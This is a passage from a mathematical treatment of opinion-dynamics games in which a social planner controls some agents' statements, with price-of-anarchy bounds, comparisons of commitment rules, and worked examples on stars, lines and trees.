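The planner needs to know that a given choice leads to a single outcome. *Agent-based Modeling* studies a network where some agents minimise the usual cost and the others' statements come from a language model. It proves (Lemma 3) that, if the language-model agents' opinions stay fixed, the other agents have exactly one equilibrium and repeated averaging converges to it. The proof does not depend on why those opinions are fixed, so it also applies to a planner's controlled agents.

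The lemma assumes that each agent gives all its neighbours equal weight, but the earlier comparison of two runs of the averaging works for any weights. The controlled statements, like the beliefs, are the same in both runs, so only the weight on other uncontrolled agents carries a difference into the next round. The largest gap between the runs therefore shrinks in every round by at least the factor

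$$q = \max_{i \in U} \frac{\sum_{j \in U,\, j \neq i} w_{ij}}{T_i}$$

which is below 1 if every uncontrolled agent puts some weight on their own belief. Two equilibria would have to stay the same distance apart while that distance shrank, so there can be only one. Controlling another agent removes terms from these sums and never raises q. On the line of three, q is 2/3 with nobody under control, 1/2 with the left-hand person under control, and 0 with both ends under control, in which case the middle person settles after one round. Ghaderi and Srikant likewise note that adding fully stubborn agents speeds up convergence.

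The lemma also covers controlled agents that stray from their assigned statements. If they stray by up to δ, the others end up within pδ of the intended equilibrium, where p is the largest share of weight that any uncontrolled agent puts on other people. Since p is at most 1, the others are never off by more than δ.

Banihashem and colleagues state the usual condition for a unique equilibrium without control, that every agent puts positive weight on their internal opinion. With control, it is enough to meet a weaker condition, that the random walk can reach an end point from every uncontrolled agent. For example, two people who listen only to each other and put no weight on their internal opinions can settle on any common opinion, but once the planner fixes one person's opinion, the other has to adopt it. Ghaderi and Srikant prove uniqueness for connected networks of mutual influence with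 at least one stubborn agent.

Convergence can be slow when no agent puts weight on a private belief. In a ring of 101 such agents, each listening to both neighbours, with one agent controlled, Ghaderi and Srikant's bounds imply that cutting the remaining error by a factor of about 2.7 takes between 100 and 2,550 rounds. Direct calculation gives about 2,070. If every agent put a third of its weight on its own belief, three rounds would be enough for a ring of any size.

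### A bound on the loss

Chen and colleagues suggest in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy* that Theorem 2 can be reused to bound the loss if the planner holds the violating agents at their socially optimal opinions, but they do not write out the argument. The theorem does not apply directly, because it concerns an equilibrium among all the agents, and a controlled agent is usually not making its best response. The proof of the theorem, however, needs only a small change.

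Choose any ε > 0. Let S contain every agent that violates the balance condition for this ε, and hold each agent in S at its optimal statement o_i. The claim is that the induced equilibrium z satisfies, for any internal opinions,

$$C(z) \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) C(o)$$

The proof of Theorem 2 starts from the sum of C_i(z) + (o_i − z_i)∂C_i/∂z_i over all agents. The second term is zero for every agent. An uncontrolled agent makes its best response, so its derivative is zero. A controlled agent's derivative is usually not zero, because the agent would prefer to say something else, but the factor o_i − z_i is zero because z_i = o_i. The sum therefore equals C(z).

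The rest of the proof rewrites this sum and splits the gap o_i − z_j into (o_i − o_j) + (o_j − z_j), as before. This gives

$$C(z) \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)C(o) + \sum_j \left[(1+\varepsilon)R_j - T_j\right](o_j - z_j)^2$$

where R_j is the influence that agent j exerts on others. For an uncontrolled agent, the balance condition makes the square bracket zero or negative. For a controlled agent the bracket may be large, but o_j − z_j is zero. The last sum is therefore never positive, and the bound follows. Controlling further agents at their optimal statements does not affect the proof, so the planner need not worry about including too many.

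The same calculation gives a sharper result. If speaker j is under control, then o_i − z_j already equals o_i − o_j, and there is no gap to split. The factor 1 + 1/ε therefore applies only to disagreement with uncontrolled speakers:

$$C(z) \le \sum_i w_{ii}(o_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_i \sum_{\substack{j \in S \\ j \neq i}} w_{ij}(o_i - o_j)^2 + \left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) \sum_i \sum_{\substack{j \notin S \\ j \neq i}} w_{ij}(o_i - o_j)^2$$

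If most agents listen mainly to controlled agents, the loss will be much smaller than the simple bound. Still, no smaller bound holds in general. On the long ring where the price of anarchy approaches 1 + 1/ε, no agent violates the condition, so the planner controls nobody and the loss stays the same.

Which agents violate the condition depends only on the weights, so the planner can choose S before knowing anyone's internal opinions, and the bound then holds for every topic. However, each assigned statement o_i generally depends on everyone's internal opinions. The result therefore bounds the price of anarchy under control only if the planner can learn those opinions after choosing S.

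### The star with its centre under control

In the star with 100 leaves (n = 101), the leaves have no listeners and meet the balance condition for every ε. Once the planner controls the centre, the bound 1 + 1/ε holds for every ε, however large, so the cost ratio must be exactly 1 and controlling one agent is enough to reach the social optimum.

When the centre believes 1 and the leaves believe 0, the planner holds the centre's statement at 2/(n + 1), or about 0.02, and the leaves move to their optimal statements on their own. The social cost falls from 50 to 0.98, as calculated earlier. Of this, 0.96 is the centre's own cost, and the centre would return to stating 1 if the planner stopped controlling it. For other beliefs, the centre's optimal statement is twice its own internal opinion plus the sum of the leaves' internal opinions, all divided by n + 1. The planner therefore has to know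 the leaves' average belief, but not each leaf's belief.

The result is almost as good in the variant where the centre listens to one leaf. Without control, the social cost there is about 22.4, or 23 times the optimum. The centre exerts influence 100 and has total weight 2, so it violates the condition for any reasonable ε. The leaf it listens to exerts influence 1 and has total weight 2, so it meets the condition up to ε = 1, which gives a simple bound of 2. With the centre held at its optimal statement, the actual ratio is about 1.00003. That leaf then says half of what the centre says, while at the optimum it would say two thirds, but both values are tiny. The sharper bound is about 1.00004, because only one link leads to an uncontrolled speaker.

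### The line of three under partial control

In the three-person line, neighbors influence each other and the possible gain is small, but the effect of each choice of whom to control is easy to follow. The table shows what happens when the planner holds different people at their optimal statements.

| Controlled agents | Statements | Cost to the left | Cost to the middle | Cost to the right | Social cost |
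|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the middle at 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3/8 |
| Left at 1/3 | 1/3, 8/15, 23/30 | 0.151 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 16/45 |
| Left at 1/3, middle at 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2, 3/4 | 0.139 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 17/48 |
| Left at 1/3, right at 2/3 | 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.139 | 1/3 |

Controlling only the middle person changes nobody's statement, because this person already says 1/2, but it lowers the limit from Theorem 2. The middle person exerts influence 2 and has total weight 3, so they violate the balance condition for any ε above 1/2, while the ends meet it up to ε = 1. Without control, the largest workable ε is therefore 1/2 and the limit is 3. With the middle person under control, ε = 1 works and the limit drops to 2. The condition identifies agents who could do a lot of damage by straying from the optimum, whether or not they do.

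Holding only the left-hand person at 1/3 removes 7/15 of the excess cost, but it moves the other two away from their optimal statements. The middle person moves from the optimum of 1/2 to 8/15, and the right-hand person moves from 3/4 to 23/30, when the optimum is 2/3. The right-hand person's cost still falls because the middle person is now closer. Holding the middle person at 1/2 as well then becomes slightly useful, lowering the total cost by another 1/720.

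With both ends under control, the group reaches the optimum. There is a simple test for when this happens. Comparing the formula for the optimum with the one for the best response shows that an uncontrolled agent will stay at o_i, given that everyone else is at the optimum, exactly when

$$\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}(o_i - o_j) = 0$$

Optimum commitment achieves the full social optimum if every uncontrolled agent meets one of two conditions. Either the agent has no listeners, like the leaves of the star, or its optimal statement equals the weighted average of its listeners' optimal statements, as it does for the middle person on the line. Whether an agent meets the second condition may depend on the beliefs. If the beliefs on the line are 0, 1 and 0, the middle person no longer meets it.

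### Fixed opinions that belong to nobody in the group

Bindel and colleagues prove (Proposition 2.7) that the price of anarchy is still at most 9/8 when some opinions never change, such as those of news sources with a fixed slant, and the other agents influence each other mutually. Their proof merges each agent's fixed neighbours into its internal opinion, as above. An agent's weighted sum of squared gaps to several fixed opinions equals the total weight times the squared gap to their weighted average, plus a constant that depends on how spread out the fixed opinions are. The constant adds equally to the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost, so it can only bring the ratio closer to 1, and the earlier limit of 9/8 applies to the rest of the cost.

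This result does not answer the planner's question, for two reasons. The optimum in Proposition 2.7 takes the fixed opinions as given and adjusts only the others, whereas the planner's benchmark is the best outcome when everyone can be directed. Bindel and colleagues also leave out the discomfort of the fixed agents, which is reasonable if a fixed agent is a newspaper but not if it is a member of the group. On the star with its centre fixed at 1, the leaves' opinions already minimise their total discomfort, so the ratio by Bindel and colleagues' measure is 1. When the centre's discomfort is included, the total is 51 times the planner's benchmark.

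When influence is mutual, the 9/8 bound does hold for optimum commitment, but the proof is different. The previous section's version of local smoothness then has constants a = 3/4 and b = 1/3, and its inequality is true for every set of statements, including those that are not an equilibrium. If the planner holds any set S of agents at their optimal statements, the extra terms again vanish, leaving C(z) ≤ ¾C(o) + ⅓C(z), and hence C(z) ≤ 9/8 · C(o). The bound can fail if the planner holds agents at other statements. For example, if two people who listen to each other both believe 0 and the planner holds one of them at 1, the other says 1/2, and the social cost rises from 0 to 7/4.

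## Whether controlled agents should state the socially optimal opinion

Optimum commitment holds each controlled agent at the opinion they would state if the planner could direct everyone. The bound of 1 + 1/ε applies when the planner does this to every violating agent. With a smaller budget, some violating agents stay free, and an opinion that is good for the group when everyone else is at the optimum may be a poor choice when they are not. In *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy*, Chen and colleagues mention an alternative, best commitment, which chooses the controlled opinions that minimise the loss given that the other agents stay selfish. They do not compare the two rules. The formulas and examples in the next four subsections are unpublished and follow from the cost function by direct calculation.

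### Finding the best commitment

For a given controlled set S, the induced equilibrium from the previous section has the form z_U = G z_S + h, where h depends only on the uncontrolled agents' beliefs and G_ia is the probability that a random walk from uncontrolled agent i ends at controlled agent a.

The social cost is a sum of squares of linear expressions in the statements. Since z_U is linear in z_S, the cost is still a sum of squares once we write it in terms of z_S alone. It is therefore a convex quadratic function, shaped like a bowl, and any point where its slope is zero is a global minimum. There is exactly one such point if every controlled agent puts some weight on their own belief. Setting the slope to zero gives one linear equation for each controlled agent a:

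$$w_{aa}(z_a - s_a) + \sum_{j \neq a} (w_{aj} + w_{ja})(z_a - z_j) + \sum_{i \in U} G_{ia} \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}(z_i - z_j) = 0$$

Without the last term, this is the averaging formula for the social optimum. The last term is the effect of a's statement on other people through the uncontrolled agents. Raising a's statement by 1 raises agent i's by G_ia, which changes the discomfort of i's listeners. The effect on i's own discomfort drops out because i has already minimised it.

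On the line of three, with beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, suppose the planner controls the left-hand person, who says c. The middle person then says 0.4 + 0.4c and the right-hand person 0.7 + 0.2c, and the social cost is

$$2c^2 - 1.4c + 0.6$$

The cost is lowest, at 0.355, when the left-hand person states c = 0.35. Committing that person to the socially optimal opinion, 1/3, gives a cost of 0.3556. The best commitment is higher than 1/3 because the other two people state 0.54 and 0.77, which are above their socially optimal opinions. If those two opinions were fixed, the best c for the group would be 0.36. But raising c also raises the right-hand person's opinion, which is already too high, so the planner stops at 0.35. The gain over committing to the socially optimal opinion is tiny, since the best commitment removes 48 per cent of the excess cost instead of 47 per cent.

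The social cost can also be written as a distance from the optimum:

$$C(z) = C(o) + (z - o)^T H (z - o)$$

Here H has off-diagonal entries −(w_ij + w_ji) for i ≠ j, and agent i's diagonal entry is w_ii plus the total weight on i's links in both directions. With k controlled agents, the outcomes the planner can bring about form a flat k-dimensional set. The best commitment picks the point of that set closest to o, while optimum commitment picks the point that matches o exactly on the controlled agents, however far the other agents' opinions end up from it.

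The best commitment never does worse than controlling no one, because the planner could always have the controlled agents state what they state at the ordinary equilibrium, and then no other agent would change its statement. By the same argument, controlling one more agent never raises the cost of the best commitment. Optimum commitment can do worse than controlling no one, and controlling one more agent can raise its cost.

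Shirzadi and colleagues report a similar convexity result for a planner who changes agents' private beliefs instead of their statements. The variance of expressed opinions plus the total disagreement across links is convex, and the planner can minimise this sum in polynomial time by changing the beliefs of k agents. The sum does not include the discomfort of misstating one's beliefs.

### A gap that grows with the network

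The difference between the rules can be far larger than on the line. In the tree with eight listeners per agent, from Bindel and colleagues, the root believes 1 and everyone else believes 0. Suppose the planner controls only the root, who says c. The next layer says c/2, the next c/4, and so on. With five layers below the root, the tree has 37,449 agents and the social cost is

$$(1-c)^2 + 124c^2$$

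Without control, the root states 1 and the cost is 124. At the social optimum, the root states about 0.123 and the cost is 0.877, so the cost without control is 141 times the optimum. If the planner holds the root at 0.123, the cost is 2.65, or 3.0 times the optimum. The planner does best by holding the root at c = 1/125 = 0.008, which gives a cost of 0.992, or 1.13 times the optimum.

| Layers below the root | Agents | No control | Root at its optimal statement | Root at the best commitment |
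|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 585 | 32 | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 37,449 | 141 | 3.0 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 19 million | 1,163 | 18.5 | 1.14 |

Once the tree is large, the ratio under optimum commitment roughly doubles with each added layer, so it grows as n^(1/3), the same rate as without control. The ratio under the best commitment never exceeds (5 + √17)/8, about 1.14.

Optimum commitment fails here because the root's optimal opinion is harmless only if the agents below cooperate. At the optimum, each agent takes their eight listeners into account and, except near the bottom of the tree, states only about a ninth of the opinion they hear. Each layer's cost is then about a tenth of the cost of the layer above, so the root's stated opinion can reflect some of its own belief. Selfish agents state half of the opinion they hear, so each layer's cost is twice that of the layer above. A planner who expects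 selfish agents has to set the root's opinion much closer to 0.

The figure of 1.13 is a cost ratio for one set of beliefs, not a bound on the price of anarchy. Suppose that one of the root's eight listeners believes 1 and everyone else, including the root, believes 0. The planner still controls only the root, which has five layers below it. Without control, the root says 0, the listener says 1/2, and the cost ratio is 17.4. At the social optimum the root would say 0.0135, but committing it to that opinion raises the ratio to 17.9, because the opinions of the listener and everyone below them rise too. The best commitment, −0.116, lowers the ratio only to 15.5. Most of the loss comes from the listener, whom the planner does not control.

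The root's statement of −0.116 lies outside the range of everyone's beliefs. A socially optimal statement always stays within that range because it is a weighted average of beliefs, but the best commitment may require a controlled agent to exaggerate to offset someone else. This may be impossible if opinions have natural limits. Chen and Lu, for example, confine all opinions to the interval from −1 to 1. With such limits, the planner's problem is still easy to solve, since it involves minimising the same convex function over a smaller set. If the limits in this tree were 0 and 1, the planner could do no better than to keep the root at 0, where it already is.

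### When optimum commitment does harm

In that tree, optimum commitment raised the cost by only about 3 per cent. The harm can be larger when two leaders share an audience. Leader L believes 1 and leader M believes 1/2, and neither listens to anyone. Thirty followers believe 0 and listen to both, and all weights are 1. If the leaders say l and m, each follower says (l + m)/3, and the social cost is

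$$(1-l)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-m\right)^2 + 20\,(l^2 - lm + m^2)$$

At the social optimum, L states the opinion 26/341 (about 0.076), M states 41/682 (about 0.060), and the social cost is 1.14. The table shows what happens under each kind of control.

| Control | L says | M says | Followers say | Social cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 13.1 |
| M at its optimal statement | 1 | 0.060 | 0.353 | 19.1 | 16.7 |
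| M at the best commitment | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 13.1 |
| L at its optimal statement | 0.076 | 0.5 | 0.192 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| L at the best commitment | 0.286 | 0.5 | 0.262 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Both at their optimal statements | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 1.14 | 1 |

Holding only M at its optimal statement makes the outcome worse than no control. Without control, each follower says 1/2 and has a cost of 1/4 for misstating its belief, 1/4 for disagreeing with L, and nothing for disagreeing with M. When the planner moves M to 0.060, the followers move to 0.353. This is closer to their beliefs, so the cost of misstating them falls to 0.125, but the cost of disagreeing with L rises to 0.418 and the cost of disagreeing with M rises to 0.086. Each follower's total cost rises from 0.5 to 0.63.

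M's optimal statement of 0.060 assumes that L has moved to 0.076. With both leaders near 0, the followers can state something close to their beliefs and agree with everyone they hear. If L still states 1, M helps the followers most by stating an opinion halfway between 1 and their beliefs. M's private belief is already exactly there, so M's best commitment is to change nothing, and a planner who can control only M cannot help.

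When the planner controls only L, having L state its socially optimal opinion removes most of the loss but still goes too far. With M at 1/2, the best statement for L is 2/7, partly because the followers have to compromise with M anyway.

Making a controlled agent state its socially optimal opinion can do unlimited harm. Suppose two leaders believe 1, and 10,000 followers believe 0 but put a weight of only 0.01 on that belief, against 1 on each leader. Without control, the followers say 0.995 and the social cost is 99.5, or 51 times the optimum. At the optimum, both leaders say about 0.02. If the planner moves only one leader there, the followers are pulled between the two and say about 0.51. The social cost rises to about 4,830, which is almost 50 times the cost without control and about 2,460 times the optimum. With many followers, the cost grows by a factor of about 1/(2w), where w is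 the followers' weight on their own beliefs, so the harm is unbounded as w approaches 0. The best opinion for a single controlled leader to state is 0.99, which lowers the social cost by half a per cent compared with no control.

### When optimum commitment is safe

Optimum commitment is safe when the planner controls every violating agent for a reasonably large ε, because the bound of 1 + 1/ε then holds whatever people believe. The planner would control both leaders in the two-leader example and everyone above the bottom layer in the tree. In both cases the remaining agents have no listeners, so the outcome is the optimum. When influence is mutual, holding any set of agents at their optimal statements keeps the cost at or below 9/8 of the optimum, so choosing the wrong agents can do little harm.

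Elsewhere, the danger comes from violating agents left uncontrolled. For each such agent j, the term [(1 + ε)R_j − T_j](o_j − z_j)² from the proof no longer vanishes and must be added to the bound. It is small if j states an opinion near o_j, and large if j has many listeners and a stubborn view. With only M controlled, L has 30 listeners and states an opinion 0.92 away from its optimal one.

A planner who cannot control every violating agent should therefore use the best commitment. Like optimum commitment, it requires knowing everyone's weights and beliefs, and its only extra step is solving one linear equation per controlled agent. Every guarantee for optimum commitment also holds for the best commitment with the same controlled set, since its social cost is never higher.

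Optimum commitment has one practical advantage for a planner who recruits agents gradually. An agent's optimal statement does not depend on who else is under control, so the planner never has to revise it. Under the best commitment, by contrast, L should say 0.286 while M is free and 0.076 once M joins. But if the planner recruits M first, optimum commitment makes the followers worse off until L joins.

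### Statements that change over time

A planner who varies the controlled agents' statements from round to round, instead of fixing them, cannot reduce the long-run social cost any further. Suppose the uncontrolled agents update by averaging in every round, while the planner varies the controlled statements in any way that keeps them bounded. Because the updates are linear, the long-run averages of everyone's statements form the equilibrium induced by fixing the controlled agents at their average statements. Since the social cost is convex, its long-run average is at least the cost of this equilibrium, which is at least the cost under the best fixed statements. Varying the statements can therefore help only during the transition, for example by overshooting at first so that a slow network settles sooner.

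Published work on leaders who change their statements mostly has a different aim. In the game that Rastgoftar studies, stubborn leaders try to bring everyone to a target opinion, 0, over a fixed number of rounds. They minimize the sum of the other agents' squared distances from 0 and the squared changes in their own opinions. The followers respond by choosing how open to be, balancing their aim of keeping the sum of their opinions near 0 against a penalty for openness. In each round, an algorithm alternately updates the leaders' choices by dynamic programming and the followers' choices by quadratic programming until both stop changing.

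In Rastgoftar's simulation, two leaders start at −1 and 1, and 96 followers start between them. The leaders' cost falls to zero over 19 rounds, but this is limited evidence of success because the cost covers only the remaining rounds and so tends to shrink as the end approaches. The leaders' objective differs sharply from the social cost. If the followers' beliefs were spread evenly between −1 and 1 and all of them said 0, their distance from the target would be zero, but their total discomfort from misstating their beliefs would be about 32, with a weight of 1 on each private belief. A planner who wanted a low social cost would allow some disagreement.

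*Simulating Opinion Dynamics in Scale-Free Networks with Strategic Influence* (Kareeva) studies two rival influencers who move simultaneously, one with target 0 and the other with target 0.4. Each influencer's cost is the average squared distance of the agents' opinions from its target, plus a penalty for effort, summed over ten rounds. The 100 agents start with random opinions between 0 and 1. The more susceptible they are, the closer their final average comes to 0, the target of the influencer they tend to trust more. The number of links in the network makes little difference.

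Moving first is not always an advantage in a Stackelberg game between two influencers. Zhen's *Stackelberg Equilibrium of Opinion Dynamics Game in Social Network* compares open-loop strategies, where influencers fix their whole plan at the start, with feedback strategies, where they respond to current opinions in each round. In an example with ten agents and twelve rounds, the leader's cost under feedback is 1.81, against 1.71 when both move at once, while the follower's cost falls from 3.75 to 3.08. Where the influencers carry more weight, leading raises the leader's cost from 1.67 to 2.69. Moving first cannot raise the planner's cost in the opinion game, because the planner commits once and can always choose the equilibrium statements. A feedback leader decides again in every round, so it cannot commit to its later choices.

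Zhen also models a real dispute in a university karate club, where an administrator wanted stable lesson prices and an instructor wanted to raise them. Zhen concludes that both would prefer to lead under feedback strategies, but once each reported cost is matched to the right person's target, both have lower costs as followers. The administrator's cost is 71.4 as follower and 74.1 as leader, and the instructor's is 483.4 as follower and 485.6 as leader. *Stackelberg Solutions in an Opinion Dynamics Game with Stubborn Agents* (Kareeva, Sedakov and Zhen, 2024) simulates the same club with the Friedkin-Johnsen model and also finds that the follower has the advantage, so each influencer has a reason to wait for the other. Whether the influencers use open-loop or feedback strategies matters little in its simulations.

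*Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (Gentil and Bhaya, 2026) measures the price of competition between influencers, which is the increase in their combined cost when they compete instead of cooperating. Each player pushes opinions towards its own goal and looks only one round ahead. In an example with three agents and two players with conflicting goals, competition raises the players' combined cost by 16.8 per cent. This total excludes the agents' discomfort. Two players can bring about only a two-dimensional set of final opinions, as can a planner with two controlled agents. In the example, the final opinions are 0.54 from the midpoint of the two goals, and the closest reachable opinions are 0.40 from it.

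Players who keep reacting can also prevent opinions from settling. In another of Gentil and Bhaya's examples, three players influence the same three agents equally, and each incurs a penalty proportional to the square of their effort. If all three revise their efforts at once in every round, opinions settle only when the penalty rate is above 7.5. At a rate of 6, disturbances eventually grow by about a fifth per round, even though the players' efforts would converge if the agents' opinions stayed fixed. If the players revise one after another, opinions settle at any positive rate. Fixed statements avoid this problem because the uncontrolled agents then move steadily towards a single equilibrium.

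## How many agents must be controlled

If the planner controls too few agents, the loss stays large no matter what those agents state. The number needed depends on the acceptable loss and on whether the planner sees the agents' internal opinions before choosing which agents to control. The opinions are called known if the planner sees them before this choice and unknown otherwise. In both cases, the planner sees them before deciding what the controlled agents state. When opinions are unknown, the controlled set must work for every possible combination of opinions, so it must be at least as large as the set needed for the worst combination when opinions are known.

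Apart from the results credited to named authors, the proofs and figures below are unpublished and follow from the cost function by direct calculation.

### Reaching the social optimum exactly

For each agent i, add up the gaps between i's socially optimal statement and those of i's listeners, weighted by how strongly they listen:

$$e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}(o_i - o_j)$$

By the earlier test for optimum commitment, a free agent stays at o_i when everyone else is at the optimum if and only if this sum is zero. If every w_ii is positive, the smallest controlled set that achieves the social optimum is the set of agents with e_i ≠ 0.

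To prove this, suppose the planner holds every agent with e_i ≠ 0 at o_i. The optimum o is then an equilibrium for the remaining agents, and it is the outcome because they have only one equilibrium. If the planner leaves out even one agent with e_i ≠ 0, that agent will not stay at o_i, so the outcome is not o. The social optimum is unique, so any other outcome costs more, and choosing other statements for the controlled agents cannot help. *Agent-based Modeling* proves uniqueness (Lemma 5) for networks where each agent listens equally to a fixed number of others, and the same proof works for any weights.

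In the star, only the centre has listeners, and its e_i is zero only if its belief equals the leaves' average belief. On the line of three, beliefs of 0, 1/2 and 1 give e_i values of −1/6, 0 and 1/6, so the planner needs to control only the two ends. Beliefs of 0, 1 and 0 give values of −1/7, 2/7 and −1/7, so the planner needs to control all three people.

The values add up to zero in both cases because influence on the line is mutual, so each link adds a gap to one agent's sum and its negative to the other's. In such a network, either the equilibrium is already optimal or the planner needs to control at least two agents. Mutual influence also reduces the formula for the optimum to e_i = w_ii(s_i − o_i)/2, so the agents to control are those who do not state their own belief at the optimum.

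The middle person on the line can be left uncontrolled only because the beliefs are symmetric. If the middle belief is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the optimal middle statement is about 0.543, and reaching the optimum requires controlling all three people. In general, an agent with listeners can be left uncontrolled only if the beliefs satisfy the linear equation e_i = 0, which has probability zero when beliefs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

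A planner who does not know the opinions has to control every agent who has a listener, because for any such agent i, some beliefs make e_i nonzero. Solving the optimum formula with i's statement at 1 and everyone else's at 0 gives such beliefs. This works because any set of statements is the social optimum for some set of beliefs.

Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis (2005), in *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games*, ask the corresponding question for jobs sent to parallel machines, where the answer is a share of the total flow.

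Exact optimality is usually a poor target, though, because the last few agents may contribute almost nothing. If i is the only free agent, its statement ends up e_i/T_i away from o_i, where T_i is again i's total weight. With R_i for the influence that i exerts on others, the excess cost is

$$\frac{(T_i + R_i)\,e_i^2}{T_i^2}$$

On the line with beliefs 0, 0.6 and 1, holding both end agents at their optimal statements and leaving the middle agent free gives a social cost 0.13 per cent above the optimum. Changing the middle belief increased the number of agents with e_i ≠ 0 from two to three, but controlling the middle agent as well barely lowers the cost.

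### A hundred stars

Chen and colleagues use a collection of separate stars to show that the number of controlled agents may have to grow with the network. Their network has n agents in m = √n stars. Each star has one centre and m − 1 followers who listen only to it, and all weights are 1.

Suppose first that all the stars look alike: every centre believes 1 and every follower believes 0. A star with a free centre costs (m − 1)/2, and a star whose centre the planner holds at its optimal statement costs (m − 1)/(m + 1). If u centres stay free, the cost ratio is therefore

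$$1 + \frac{u(m-1)}{2m}$$

With n = 10,000, there are 100 stars of 100 agents. The ratio is 50.5 without control, 5.95 with 90 centres under control, and about 1.5 with 99. To bring it down to 2, the planner has to control 98 centres. With a million agents in 1,000 stars, the planner has to control 998 centres to reach the same ratio. The number of agents the planner must control grows without limit as n grows, although their share of all agents falls from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent in these two examples.

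If the stars differ, a planner who can see the beliefs does better. Let g be the gap between a centre's belief and the belief that its followers share. Both the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost of a star are proportional to g², so the cost ratio is

$$1 + \frac{m-1}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{sum of } g^2 \text{ over free stars}}{\text{sum of } g^2 \text{ over all stars}}$$

The planner should therefore control the centres of the stars with the largest gaps. If the gaps are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, controlling 74 centres is enough for a ratio of 2. If only ten centres disagree with their followers, controlling those ten achieves the optimum.

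| Centres under control | All stars alike | Gaps from 0.01 to 1, largest first | Unknown opinions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 50 | 25.8 | 7.3 | 50.5 |
| 90 | 5.95 | 1.06 | 50.5 |
| 99 | 1.5 | 1.0001 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the planner does not know the opinions, it must control every centre to improve the worst-case ratio. If one centre is left free, it may be the only one that disagrees with its followers. Its star then produces the whole loss, and the ratio is (m + 1)/2 = 50.5.

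A planner can control far fewer agents than the worst case requires if every agent's belief is an independent draw from the same distribution. Even with no control, the expected equilibrium cost of the hundred stars is then only about 1.98 times the expected optimal cost. Most of this cost comes from differences among the followers of each centre, which no centre can remove. However, controlling so few agents gives no protection on a topic where one centre disagrees with all its followers.

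The closest published comparison of known and unknown opinions is *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (Tu, Neumann and Gionis, 2023). It studies an attacker with the opposite aim, who wants to increase disagreement, or the variance of the expressed opinions, in a network of mutual influence. The attacker changes the private beliefs of k people to the extreme value 1. In experiments on real networks, an attacker who sees only the network increases disagreement about as much as one who also sees everyone's beliefs. Tu, Neumann and Gionis also prove that the less informed attacker comes within a constant factor of the other if most people start close to a common opinion and some technical conditions hold. With the constants they suggest as reasonable and a common opinion of 1/2, the guaranteed factor is at most 1/14, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

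That result depends on the attacker introducing an opinion far from everyone else's, which makes the small differences among the original beliefs unimportant. The planner in the opinion game has no such advantage. Shrinking all the differences in belief by the same factor leaves the cost ratio unchanged, so near-agreement does not help the planner identify which agents matter.

### Violating agents are an upper limit

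Chen and colleagues state that k must be at least the number of violating agents, those who fail the balance condition. Guaranteeing a bounded loss does not always require this many. Controlling every violating agent is always enough for the bound of 1 + 1/ε, but the planner may need to control far fewer to keep the loss bounded.

Consider n/2 separate pairs, each with a leader who listens to nobody and a follower who listens to the leader, with all weights equal to 1. Each leader exerts influence 1 and has total weight 1, so it fails the balance condition for every ε > 0. Half the agents are therefore violating agents. Each pair is a two-agent star, which has a price of anarchy of 3/2. For example, if the leader believes 1 and the follower believes 0, then at equilibrium the leader says 1, the follower says 1/2, and the pair's cost is 1/2. At the optimum, the leader says 2/3, the follower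 says 1/3, and the cost is 1/3.

The pairs do not affect each other, so the whole network's price of anarchy is also 3/2 for any number of pairs. A planner who accepts a ratio of 2 does not need to control any agents, even though the number of violating agents grows with n.

A centre with 99 followers and a centre with one follower both fail the condition, but the price of anarchy is 50.5 in the first star and 1.5 in the second. If a network consists only of such stars, a planner who wants a price of anarchy of at most ρ on every topic does not need to control centres with up to 2(ρ − 1) followers.

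The claim is correct in a narrower sense. The proof of the bound 1 + 1/ε requires every free agent to meet the balance condition, so a planner who relies on that proof must control every agent that violates the condition. In the network of pairs, the planner must also control all n/2 leaders to reach the full optimum when opinions are unknown.

Theorem 3 of Chen and colleagues, about the random tree with few violating agents, also leaves open how many of them the planner has to control. In the earlier example of such a tree, where agents put weight 0.1 on their own beliefs and only the root believes 1, controlling the root is enough to bring the social cost close to the optimum. If the planner holds the root at 0, everyone else says 0 too and the social cost is 0.1, which is within a factor of 1.4 of the optimum whatever the shape of the tree.

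With unknown opinions, controlling the root is not enough, because a similar loss can start lower down. Suppose everyone in the branch below an agent ten layers from the root believes 1, and everyone else, including that agent, believes 0. The root's statement has almost no effect at that distance. The agent says roughly 0, and each layer of the branch again adds about 0.11 to the cost on average. The optimal cost is at most 1.1, the cost if the agent says 1 instead. The ratio still grows with the logarithm of n, though more slowly than before.

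### The tree with eight listeners per agent

The tree with eight listeners per agent, from Bindel and colleagues, shows the effect of intermediate budgets. About 7n/8 of the agents are in the bottom layer, 7n/64 in the layer above it, 7n/512 in the next, and so on. The agents above the bottom layer, about n/8 in total, all have listeners and violate the balance condition for every ε.

Controlling the root alone is nearly enough when only the root believes 1, but other known beliefs can require controlling far more agents. Suppose everyone above the bottom layer believes 1/2, and each of the 7n/64 agents one layer above the bottom has eight listeners who all believe 0 or all believe 1. Each agent in the next layer up has equal numbers of these two kinds of group below it. The cost ratio is then 1 plus twice the share of the 7n/64 agents who stay free, so reducing it to 2 requires controlling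 half of them.

If the opinions are unknown, the planner can begin from the top of the tree and hold every agent at least two layers above the bottom at its optimal statement. This takes about n/64 agents and keeps the ratio at or below 3. To see why, take any free agent r one layer above the bottom, and measure all opinions from the statement of the agent above, so that this statement counts as 0. Let s be r's belief and a the average belief of its eight listeners. If r says x, the total cost of r and its listeners is

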